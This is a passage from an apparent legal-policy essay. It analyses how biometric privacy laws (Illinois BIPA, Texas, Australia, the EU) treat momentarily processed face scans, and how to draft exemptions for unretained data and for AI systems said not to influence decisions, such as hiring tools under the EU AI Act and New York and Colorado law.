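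In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the verbs in the consent rule all mean to gain control. Restaurant staff scanned a finger to see their payslips, and a computer compared each scan with a stored one. The court ruled that the employer collected the fingerprint with every scan, not only the first. This helps a customer who wants to sue the shop, because the camera at the door makes the same kind of comparison. However, White Castle knew who its employees were, while the shop does not know who most of its customers are.

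Later cases have mostly concerned who gains control. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), users complained that Apple's phones made templates of their fingers and faces to unlock. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the claim because the phone stored the templates, the users could delete them or switch the feature off, and nobody alleged that Apple kept copies on its servers. The court said the users' theory "equates the product with the company". It treated the phone as a tool that its owner used to capture a fingerprint.

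Samsung's Gallery app makes a template of each face in the phone's photographs and groups pictures of the same person. It was a harder case because users could not turn the feature off. On August 7, 2026, in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of the phone owners' lawsuit. The court assumed without deciding that the templates were biometric data. It held that "possession" and the verbs in the consent rule all require some control over the data, and that the owners had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had any. The owners did not claim that the templates had left their phones, or that Samsung could access, change or use them. They pointed out that photographs could be backed up to Samsung's cloud, but the court would not infer that the templates were backed up too.

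The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, an old drawing aid that projects a subject's image onto paper. An artist might use one to fill a portfolio with accurate portraits, and nobody would say that the manufacturer possessed the faces. The comparison is fair about who owns the results but weaker about choice, because an artist decides to draw each face, whereas the Gallery app scans every face in every photograph whether or not the device's owner wants it to.

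Trial judges had disagreed about this. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), a federal judge let a similar claim proceed because the users could neither see nor delete the face data on their own devices. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), another judge dismissed such a claim, reasoning that a company can control software without controlling the data people gather with it. *"Possess" or "Collect" under Illinois' BIPA* (Mancall-Bitel, Provance et al., 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit has resolved the split. The court has done so for the federal trial courts under it, but it was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and the Illinois court remains free to disagree.

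The Appellate Court of Illinois took the same view in January 2026 in *Salinas v. Arthur Schuman Midwest, LLC*. Two women worked at a food factory in Elgin through staffing agencies. The agencies enrolled them in the factory's fingerprint time clocks and told them how to use the clocks, but could not see the fingerprint data, which the factory controlled. The court held that the consent rule covers the acquisition of biometric data, "not proximity to it", so the agencies were not liable. The claims against the factory's operator continued.

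None of these three decisions depended on how long anyone kept the data. Samsung was outside the Act even though its templates stayed on the phones indefinitely. A shop that holds a customer's template on its own server for four milliseconds has a weaker defense than Samsung, because the shop chose the software, wrote the watchlist and acts on the alerts. The camera's supplier would probably be covered if the templates passed through its own computers, but not if everything ran on the shop's server.

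That gives suppliers a reason to keep data on the customer's premises, which is usually good for privacy. The Australian regulator recommends processing on the device for the same reason. But the control test could leave a gap if a supplier sold the shop a sealed box that computed the templates, compared them, and sent out only alerts. The shop would say it could not access the templates, and the supplier would say it had only sold a tool. *Barnett* suggests that the shop, as the user of the tool, does the collecting. *Salinas* gives the shop a counterargument, because the court relied partly on the agencies' inability to reach the data. A drafter can avoid the problem by applying the duty to whoever "uses a system to compare" faces.

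The control test also does little to protect people who appear in someone else's photographs. When the Gallery app makes a template of a friend's face, the friend, unlike the users in *Barnett*, has not captured her own data. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so under the courts' reasoning the phone's owner might be the one who needs the friend's signature. The legislature probably did not intend that result, and a court would probably try to avoid it.

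### The argument for leaving momentary processing out

The Security Industry Association (2023), a trade group for makers of security equipment, argued in a brief supporting Meta against Zellmer that requiring written consent for a scan that lasts a fraction of a second would make face-matching cameras at doors unlawful, however carefully their owners delete the data. Such a camera has to scan everyone, including strangers whom its owner cannot notify beforehand or ask for a signature. Its examples of other systems that would also become unlawful include locks that let residents of care homes in and out, and school cameras that watch for banned trespassers.

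If the shop had to stop each of its 5,000 daily visitors for 20 seconds to explain the system and get a signature, that would take almost 28 hours of staff time a day. Anyone on the watchlist would refuse to sign.

There is also an argument in principle for exempting data deleted within milliseconds. The Pay By Touch bankruptcy, which prompted BIPA, put stored fingerprints at risk of being sold, and a deleted template cannot be sold. A guard who knows the banned customers by sight also checks every face at the door and forgets nearly all of them, and no law requires the customers' consent for that. If software does the same thing and deletes the data sooner, it is not obvious why the law should treat it worse. If the law treats an operator that deletes at once like one that keeps everything, operators have less reason to delete.

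The courts' decisions contain answers to most of these objections. The practical one is about consent, but a law can waive consent for some systems and keep its other duties. Australia did this for Bunnings, which still needed clear signs and a risk assessment. The objection is stronger in Illinois, because BIPA has no general exception for security. A judge who wants to excuse the care-home lock from consent has to find that the Act does not apply to it at all.

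Quick deletion helped Bunnings win and made the interference in the German case less serious. Operators therefore have a legal incentive to delete data quickly, although the law still applies to them.

The comparison with the guard is harder to answer. The German judges rightly noted that automatic analysis greatly expands what the police can do. No officer could check every plate on a motorway. A guard at one door is closer to the software's equal, though he can remember perhaps a few dozen faces and the software can search thousands. The better answer is that somebody has to control what goes on the list. If the law ignores the people who don't match, none of them can object to the watchlist, as the Bavarian driver discovered between 2008 and 2018, even if it includes everyone who once returned too many goods. Nobody can tell before a scan whom the law would ignore, because that depends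 on the scan's result.

The argument for excluding these data therefore holds if a law's only tool is consent, but not if the law can adjust its duties. It also holds for systems whose purpose has nothing to do with the particular person, such as a phone that detects a face in order to focus. Germany's exception for untargeted technical capture covers roughly that case for the state, and Australia's emphasis on purpose might cover it for companies.

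### Where the legal systems still differ

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves little room to argue that data deleted within milliseconds are exempt, because it defines processing to include any operation on personal data, even erasing them. The German and English decisions on fundamental rights support the same conclusion, as do the regulators in Canada and New Zealand. How much prompt deletion helps the operator varies more.

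| Legal system | Is an unmatched scan covered if the data are deleted at once? | Effect of prompt deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (police) | Yes, since 2018, except for untargeted technical capture | Makes the interference lighter, though still of considerable weight |
| England and Wales (police) | Yes, since 2019 | Makes the effect on each person negligible |
| EU data protection law | Yes | May help to justify the processing |
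| Australia | Yes, with no minimum time | Helps to justify collecting without consent |
| New Zealand | Yes, in the regulator's view | Counts as a safeguard |
| Canada | Yes, in the regulators' view | Did not remove the need for consent |
| Illinois | Unsettled | Might take the scan outside the Act |

Illinois law is unsettled on this question because the Ninth Circuit decided Zellmer's case on whether the face signature could identify him, and the Seventh Circuit decided Samsung's on control. The text of BIPA supports both sides. A company must tell people that their biometric data are "being collected or stored", and the word "or" suggests that a company can collect data without storing them. But it must also tell them the "length of term" for which it is collecting, storing and using the data, which suggests that the legislature had lasting records in mind. If BIPA covers such data, a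 shop could meet the second requirement by writing "four milliseconds" on its form, but it would still need a signature from each of its 5,000 visitors a day.

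## Writing an exemption for data that are not kept

Once a law covers momentary processing, makers of harmless systems will ask for an exemption. A phone that finds a face in order to focus, or a sensor that counts people through a door, does little damage and could not work if its operator had to ask for everyone's consent. The usual draft is too simple in exempting any system that keeps no data, because deletion prevents only some harms.

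### What deletion prevents

Deletion reduces the harms that depend on stored data. A thief who breaks into the shop's server finds no ordinary customers' faces to steal. The shop cannot tell the police in March who visited in January, and it cannot sell the faces or find a new use for them later.

Deleting data does not prevent a match at the door, a refusal of entry, or an inference that somebody acts on at once. An advertising screen can infer that a passer-by is over sixty, show her an advertisement for funeral insurance half a second later, and then delete her data. Deletion does prevent anyone from searching for a person among past visitors, but an operator can still add someone to a watchlist and search for that person among everyone who enters afterward.

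To illustrate the difference, suppose that 10,000 people visit the shop each day and none are on the watchlist. The software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, and the guard stops everyone it flags. The shop keeps the record of each alert for 30 days.

| | Shop keeps every scan for 30 days | Shop deletes scans that set off no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a thief could copy | 300,000 | 300 |
| People wrongly stopped each day | 10 | 10 |

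Deleting the other faces reduces the stored data by 99.9 percent, but the guard still stops ten innocent people a day. He could stop fewer by comparing the pictures more carefully, whether or not the server deleted those faces.

Deleting data can also hide a harm. Suppose that 8,000 of the visitors are white and 2,000 are black, and that each group gets five of the ten false alerts. The false alert rate is then 0.0625 percent for white visitors and 0.25 percent for black visitors, which is four times as high. The shop has records of the ten alerts but not of the other visitors, so the system appears equally accurate for both groups. To find the problem, someone would have to make a separate count of visitors by race or test the software on volunteers.

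### What survives deletion

Operators who promise deletion usually mean they will delete the picture, or the picture and the template. Other traces can remain, and an inspector needs a different check for each.

| What can survive | How it comes about | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | The server and the guards' phones store a picture and a time | Have a tester on the watchlist set one off, then look for it on every device and in the backups after the promised deletion date |
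| Scores | Engineers store similarity scores to help them set the threshold | Export the database and look for scores from visitors who set off no alert |
| Templates | A contractor's database stores them, as at Cadillac Fairview | Compute a tester's template in advance and search all storage for anything close to it |
| Logs | Error reports and crash files copy whatever is in memory | Cause a fault in the middle of a scan and read what the software writes |
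| Supplier's copies | The software sends data out for maintenance or improvement | Measure the traffic leaving the shop and read the contract |
| Model weights | The supplier trains a model on the faces before deleting them | Inspect the training records, since tests on the model rarely settle the matter |

Match scores can be used to recognize a person, just as a face template can. If the watchlist has 500 entries, each visitor gets 500 scores, which together describe how that face differs from 500 others. The same person will get similar scores tomorrow, so anyone who keeps the scores can recognize returning visitors without keeping any templates.

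The traffic check relies on the volume of data sent. If a template consists of 512 numbers of four bytes each, 10,000 templates take up about 20 megabytes, while ten alerts with a 50-kilobyte picture each take up half a megabyte. An inspector can see that difference even if the supplier encrypts everything, but a supplier determined to cheat could hide the templates among software updates and diagnostic reports.

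Deletion faults tend to come from a particular setting or update, so an inspector can learn more from a few tests under difficult conditions, such as during a crash or just after an upgrade, than from thousands of ordinary visits.

Chatbots can also keep data in less obvious places. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* describes systems that look up documents in an external index, which stores real copies. It also notes that operators may log prompts and answers and cache intermediate results.

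Model weights are the hardest item on the list. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court held that a language model's memorization of song lyrics was a reproduction under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). According to passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters without needing to know how memorization works. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI announced an appeal (Härting, *GEMA wins against OpenAI*).

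A customer's face might appear only once in training data, whereas popular lyrics appear many times, so nobody is likely to recover the face from a face matcher. But the supplier has still used the face to improve a product it sells. An exemption for data that are not kept should therefore not cover data used for training, even if nobody can recover them from the model.

### The five conditions in EU copyright law

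Copyright lawyers met this problem early, because a computer cannot display a page without first copying it into memory. The EU's 2001 copyright directive, often called the InfoSoc Directive, exempts some temporary copies in Article 5(1). The EU's Court of Justice divides the exemption into five conditions, all of which a copy must meet:

1. It is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
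4. Its sole purpose is to enable a lawful use of the work, or its transmission in a network between third parties by an intermediary.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

The court first applied them in the European Court of Justice's *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009). Infopaq monitored the Danish press for paying customers, in a way that resembles the shop's system:

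1. Staff scanned whole newspapers, and the scanner made an image of each page.
2. Software converted the image into text and deleted the image.
3. It searched the text for a customer's keywords, saved each hit with the five words on either side, and deleted the text.
4. It printed the eleven-word extracts for the people who wrote summaries.

The articles without a keyword correspond to the shop's unmatched customers, and the extract to the alert. A person who reads the papers and writes summaries corresponds to the guard who knows the banned customers by sight, and both sides agreed that this person could do so without the publishers' consent.

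The court interpreted the conditions strictly, because they define an exception to the author's rights. A copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the software then deletes it automatically. The court reasoned that deletion is uncertain if it depends on a person's choice. The image and the text file could pass this test, but the printout could not, because paper lasts until somebody destroys it. That failure alone meant Infopaq needed consent for the whole process.

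In the shop's case, the picture on the guard's phone is equivalent to the printout. A drafter who followed the court would deny the whole system the exemption, which would protect all 10,000 visitors, not only the ten who set off an alert.

The Danish Supreme Court then asked whether Infopaq could go ahead if it stopped printing. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered largely in Infopaq's favor. It did not matter that staff fed in the pages by hand, because the copying took place entirely within a process that could not work properly without it. The use was lawful because neither EU nor Danish law restricted writing summaries.

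The word "incidental" allows some copies to last longer. The CJEU's *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd* (2014), usually called *Meltwater* after another monitoring company, concerned the copies a browser makes when someone reads a web page. The on-screen copy disappears when the reader moves on. The copy in the browser's cache, which speeds up later visits, stays until new material overwrites it. According to the passages collected in IPPT's *On-screen and cached copies when viewing a website* (2014), the court counted the on-screen copy as transient and the cached copy as incidental, because a cached copy has no existence or purpose apart from browsing.

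That leniency suits newspaper articles better than faces. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption (2013) acknowledged in *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* that experts can sometimes retrieve deleted files, but he set the point aside because ordinary internet users do not do so. A publisher loses little if a technician recovers one article from a reader's disk, but the exemption has failed if a technician recovers 10,000 faces from the shop's disk. A drafter should therefore leave out "or incidental" and require deletion that nobody can reverse.

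Sumption also warned that the five conditions overlap and affect each other's meaning, so courts read them together. A drafter who wants an inspector to check the conditions one at a time has to make them more distinct than the directive does.

### What a time limit misses

American copyright law relies on duration instead. A copy exists only if the work stays in some medium "for a period of more than transitory duration". In the Cablevision case, which Aereo later designed its antennas around, Cablevision's remote recorder passed every channel through two buffers, which store data briefly. One held no more than 1.2 seconds of programming. The other held a tenth of a second of each channel while the server checked whether any customer had asked to record the program. If nobody had, new data overwrote the old.

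Judge Denny Chin had decided at trial that Cablevision's buffers made copies, because over time they reproduced everything it carried. The appeals court disagreed. Judge Walker (2008), in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc*, wrote that no data stayed in a buffer for more than 1.2 seconds before the system automatically overwrote them. The broadcasters argued that this was long enough to make a copy from, but Walker answered that their argument would leave the statute's words about duration with no effect. Earlier courts had found copying where software stayed in memory for minutes. Walker called the question fact-specific, so it is unclear whether data kept for thirty seconds would count as a copy.

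Bunnings kept its face scans for only 4.17 milliseconds, about 1/288 of the time Cablevision's buffer held data, but the Australian tribunal still found that Bunnings had collected them. The two laws are worded differently, and the companies also used the data differently. When no Cablevision customer wanted a cartoon, buffering it left its owner no worse off, whereas Bunnings used each scan to decide whether to call a member of staff.

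An exemption based only on how quickly data are deleted can cover a system that profits from those data. A hypothetical screen in a station estimates the age of each passer-by, deletes the image of the face after 10 milliseconds, and charges advertisers 2 cents for every viewer it places between 18 and 34. If 10,000 people pass in a day and 3,000 are in that group, the owner earns $60. The screen would qualify for the exemption whether the limit were one second or a fiftieth of a second.

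The fifth copyright condition deals with that screen. In the second *Infopaq* ruling, the CJEU accepted that temporary copies may save money, as the scans did by making summaries quicker to write, because the saving arises only when somebody makes lawful use of the articles. A copy has independent economic significance, and so fails the condition, when its maker is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copy itself, as the screen's owner does. The court added that copies also fail if they change the work, since they then serve the use of something different. One could say the same of a face that software has turned into an age estimate, though the analogy is loose.

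This condition is harder to apply than a time limit. Nearly everything a shop does has an economic purpose, and the court conceded that any access to a protected work has economic significance. The shop could argue that its cameras meet the condition because the scans have no value apart from security, just as Infopaq's scans had none apart from the summaries. This argument works if security checks on every customer are a lawful use. In copyright, the rest of the law determines which uses are lawful, but a privacy statute may have no such rule to refer to, so the drafter has to list the acceptable uses.

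The EU court has not yet decided how the conditions apply to a chatbot that looks up news articles before answering. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), concluded on November 3, 2026 that the technical copies such a chatbot makes may or may not need permission, depending on the circumstances.

### Chatbots defined by their memory

New York made retention part of a definition instead of an exemption. Its law on AI companions, as published in the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship with a user by doing three things:

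1. It retains information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep it going.
2. It asks unprompted questions about emotions.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

The definition joins the three features with "and", so a supplier who removes any one of them is outside the law. Suppose a chatbot asks how its user is feeling, plays the part of her boyfriend for hours, and deletes everything when she closes the app. It probably is not an AI companion under New York's law. The state's lawyers could argue that every message is an "interaction", so the chatbot retains earlier ones during the session. The supplier would reply that "retaining" means keeping something after the session ends.

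The memory requirement makes some sense, because people usually grow attached over weeks, and a companion that remembers a user's dog is better at keeping her as a user. But self-harm, which the same section defines, can follow from one bad night. A supplier might also store the history on the user's phone and send it to the server with each message, so that the companion remembers everything while the supplier's own computers retain nothing. Since the definition covers a "system", a court would probably include the phone app in it, but the supplier could argue otherwise.

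New York's definition of "emotional recognition algorithms" includes software that detects emotion in text, which avoids one gap in the European Commission's draft guidelines.

California's *SB243* covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and keeping up a relationship "across multiple interactions". *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that this definition is slightly broader than New York's because it doesn't mention keeping a user's history or starting unprompted conversations.

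The boyfriend chatbot that forgets each conversation is more likely to fall within this definition, because the definition depends on what the system can do. The result is still uncertain, because a supplier could say that a chatbot cannot sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions" if it greets the user as a stranger every evening. The user might answer that it has the same name, voice and manner each time, and that she remembers their earlier conversations. A drafter could settle the point by adding "whether or not the system retains information between sessions".

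Both states exclude customer service bots. New York also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Many people confide in general-purpose assistants that companies market as productivity tools, so this exclusion may exempt more systems than the memory requirement does.

### The Texas exemptions

Texas requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier, such as a record of face geometry, for a commercial purpose. It also restricts the sale of these identifiers, requires companies to store them with reasonable care, and sets a deadline for destroying them. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The state's 2025 AI law added exemptions that took effect on January 1, 2026. The biometric law's current text is in the Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*.

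The first exemption covers the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers in developing or offering AI systems, unless somebody uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". It is almost the opposite of a non-retention exemption, because it lets a developer store faces indefinitely if the system is not used to identify people. For example, a developer could keep a million faces that it used to build an age estimator.

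Whether the exemption applies also depends on how the model is used later. If a company trains a model on faces in 2026 and a customer uses it to identify people in 2028, the exemption no longer fits, but by then it is too late to ask the people in the pictures. The legislature partly dealt with this in a separate rule for identifiers that a company captured for training and later uses for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), which welcomes the law, describes that rule as bringing back the duties of notice, consent and destruction, but the rule mentions only possession, destruction and penalties. It also covers only the identifiers, and a trained model is probably not a "record of hand or face geometry", so a company could delete the faces and go on selling the model.

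The second exemption, for security, covers developing or deploying an AI system to prevent, detect or respond to fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity". The shop's camera very likely qualifies if the watchlist consists of thieves and people who threatened staff. The exemption removes all of the section's requirements, including those on storage, sale and destruction, and does not require the shop to delete anything. Bunnings, by contrast, was excused only from getting consent, and had to produce evidence of violence in its stores. A Texas shop might be able to keep all 10,000 faces a day, subject to any other privacy laws that apply. A court could still limit the exemption by holding that selling the faces is not part of deploying a security system.

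Both exemptions apply only to AI systems, which Texas, much like the EU, defines as systems that infer how to generate outputs. A Texas supplier therefore wants its product to count as AI, unlike the European lender with a regression model. A face matcher that ran on hand-written measurements, like Bledsoe's in the 1960s, would have to comply with the full statute.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has a separate rule for state and local bodies. Its definition of biometric data leaves out "a video or audio recording or data generated from a video or audio recording". This appears to exclude the face templates a city computes from stored video. If a live camera that saves nothing makes no "recording", its templates are covered, and a city would have fewer duties if it kept the video.

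### A weak clause and a strong one

The weak clause fits on one line: "This Act does not apply to personal data that the operator does not keep."

A stronger version borrows automatic deletion and the economic test from copyright, and lists the acceptable uses:

"The duty to obtain consent does not apply to personal data that a system processes for a function listed in the Schedule, if all of the following are true:

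1. The system deletes the data automatically and irreversibly as soon as the function no longer needs them, and always within ten seconds.
2. Nobody keeps anything computed from the data that relates to one person, including a template, score, alert or log entry, and nobody uses the data to train a model.
3. The system does not compare anyone with a list and produces no output about a particular person.
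4. Nobody profits from the data except through that function.
5. The operator holds test results, less than a year old, that demonstrate the first two points.

All other duties in this Act continue to apply."

The Schedule might list counting people, focusing a camera, opening a door for whoever approaches, and relaying data through a network. The list will go out of date, but this does little harm in an exemption, because the maker of a new, harmless device has good reason to ask for its addition. A list of regulated uses would be harder to keep current, because the people scanned by a new, harmful device may never hear of it.

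| System | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Shop camera | Exempt for the 9,990 visitors who set off no alert | Not exempt, because it compares everyone with a list |
| People counter that reports only totals | Exempt | Exempt |
| Age estimator that tells a cashier to ask for identification | Exempt | Not exempt, because it produces an output about one customer |
| Station screen that sells audience figures by age | Exempt | Not exempt, because estimating age is not in the Schedule |
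| Chatbot without memory | Exempt | Not exempt, because it answers one person about that person's affairs |

The weak clause treats all five almost alike, since none keeps the data it captures. Under the strong clause, the shop needs another legal ground for scanning without consent, such as a security exception with its own test of necessity. Such an exception is a better place to argue about the watchlist than an exemption for data that are not kept.

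The people counter loses its exemption if it stores a description of each body to avoid counting someone twice in an afternoon, because that breaks the ten-second limit. It also loses the exemption if it recognizes staff in order to leave them out of the total, because that requires comparing people with a list. The operator could instead have staff use another door.

The age estimator is the most borderline case. A request for identification inconveniences the customer for a few seconds, and the estimate may help a shop obey the law on selling alcohol. A legislature might reasonably add that use to the Schedule, but it would also have to relax the third condition and say what happens to an adult whom the software repeatedly mistakes for a child.

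Getting consent is easy for the chatbot, because the user is already typing to it. The duties toward a user in distress matter more, and they do not depend on whether the chatbot keeps data about her after the conversation. A law on companion chatbots should therefore not exempt systems without memory.

The fifth condition puts the risk of a mistake on the operator. Cadillac Fairview would have claimed the weak exemption in good faith, but the strong clause would have required it to check for leftover templates first. The clause should also state that the exemption ends as soon as an operator keeps a record, so that an operator who finds a forgotten database cannot claim the exemption for the months before the discovery.

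## Exemptions for systems said not to influence a decision

The other common exemption based on outcomes covers systems that do not influence any decision. Suppliers can easily claim it because in most offices a person still signs the decision letter.

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. Software ranks them by how well they fit the advertisement, and a recruiter reads the top 20, interviews five people and hires one. A person chose among those 20, but the software alone determined which 480 applications nobody read. The supplier has a fair claim to the exemption if "decision" means only the hiring, but no claim if it also includes choosing which applications to read.

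### The four conditions and the profiling rule

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, spans eight areas, including education, policing and employment. Recruitment is on it, with specific mention of software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Under the Article 6(3) filter, the provider of a listed system may treat it as not high-risk if the provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

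- (a) a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates
- (b) improving the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text
- (c) detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, flagging a teacher's inconsistent grades)
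- (d) preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

All four exemptions are based on the idea that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a system does so if it affects the substance of the decision, and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behavior. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission adds that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling requires a prediction or judgment. Software that scores the risk of a shipment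 from its container number, route and payment method does not profile anyone.

This override probably excludes more systems from the exemption than the four conditions do. Much of Annex III concerns judgments about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a school place or a benefit, and software that makes or suggests those judgments will nearly always involve profiling. The filter therefore applies mostly to clerical software used alongside those judgments.

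No authority approves the provider's conclusion in advance. The provider assesses its own system and must write down the assessment before selling it, covering four points:

1. the system's intended purpose
2. why it falls under a listed use
3. which condition applies, and why
4. why the system does not profile anyone

National authorities can ask for this document at any time. They can also re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. Otherwise the filter removes all the high-risk duties for both the provider and the employer that uses the system.

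### What the 2026 amendments did to registration

The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) also requires the provider to register itself and the exempted system in an EU database. The database is public, except for systems used in policing, migration and border control. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems, so providers would only have to keep the internal document.

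The EU's data protection authorities advised against the proposal in a joint opinion in January 2026. Digital rights groups also campaigned against it. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organizations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, called it one of the most dangerous parts of the package. Their best argument is that inspectors can ask for a provider's assessment only if they know the provider has exempted a system, and they wouldn't know that without a register.

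The Council restored the duty in its position of March 13, 2026, and the Parliament did the same on March 26. Both dates come from a summary of the negotiations by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Parliament adopted its amendments to the whole package by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

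The final regulation keeps registration but deletes two of the nine items in each entry: the list of countries where the provider sells the system and a short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. The entry still gives the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. An entry for the ranking tool might read "organizes job applications; preparatory task". A rejected applicant or a journalist couldn't tell from this that "organizes" means "ranks", and only authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

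In a recital, the European Union defends the cut in what providers must register as proportionate because these systems pose no significant risk. That reasoning is circular, since the register exists to let others check the provider's judgment of the risk. The cut also saves very little work. The provider already has to write out its reasons for its internal assessment, so publishing a summary would take a few minutes. Dropping the list of countries does save some upkeep.

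Providers do not have to register until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, so the register cannot yet show how many of them rely on the filter or which of its conditions they use most often.

### How the Commission reads the filter

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2, 2026. The Commission published drafts on May 19, and its page for the guidelines still has only those drafts. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. Like the Commission's other guidelines, these will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to start from them, so a provider that departs from them will need good written reasons.

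The Commission says that the four conditions are exhaustive and that it will read them narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. There is no separate assessment of risk, so a provider whose system meets none of the conditions cannot claim an exemption by arguing that it is harmless, and a system that meets one is exempt even if some risk remains. This makes the conditions easier to apply than a general test of harm. But the Commission adds that providers must interpret them in light of the rule against materially influencing the outcome, so providers must still consider effects when interpreting each task.

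The Commission says a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Human oversight is already one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider that could rely on it to leave the category would be using one duty to avoid all the others. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory.

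The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labeling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | The same kind of comparison, if the software also evaluates the staff who made the decisions |
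| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions that apply to benefits | Recommending how to decide the case |

In the Commission's recruitment examples, software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications, or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register is exempt. Software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is also exempt, but software that generates the qualifications itself and then checks candidates against them is not. The Commission assesses linked modules together, so a supplier should not gain an exemption by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look exempt.

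Two of these exemptions look too generous. The bar-membership check returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and a lawyer whose name is spelled differently in the register gets "not confirmed". The Commission relies on staff to follow up such cases, although it has just explained that human review alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. It also exempts software that extracts information from résumés into a database recruiters can search. If the database lists results by relevance and the recruiter opens only the first page, the database has ranked the applicants.

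### New York, Colorado and California

American legislators have mostly tried to describe how much a tool contributes to a decision. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. Employers using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

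The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed those words in its rules. A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

1. relies solely on the tool's output
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

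The second test is easy to avoid. Suppose the recruiter adds up three marks for each applicant, with 35 percent for experience, 35 percent for a written exam and 30 percent for the software's score. The software carries less weight than either of the others, so the employer needs no audit. But suppose all 500 applicants get full marks for experience, their exam results run from 80 to 85 out of 100, and the software's scores run from 0 to 100. The exam can then separate two applicants by at most 1.75 points and the software by as much as 30, so the software determines almost the entire ranking. The city could reply that the combined total is the output of an automated tool, and the employer could answer that adding three numbers is ordinary arithmetic.

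Colorado's 2024 AI Act used broader wording, covering AI systems that made a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. A substantial factor was an AI output that assisted in the decision and was capable of altering its outcome, so the Act could cover a tool that rarely changed the result. Colorado also copied two of the EU's four conditions as exemptions, the ones for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in decisions.

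That law never took effect. A large AI developer sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined on its side (Holland & Knight, 2026). On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a continuing challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

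Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, nearly the same wording as the EU's filter. Its broad definition of the technology, as quoted by CFO Dive, includes any computed output about a person, such as "rankings, scores, or other information", that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision. The duties are much lighter than under the 2024 law it replaces. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a shift from managing the risk of discrimination to giving notice, keeping records and providing human review.

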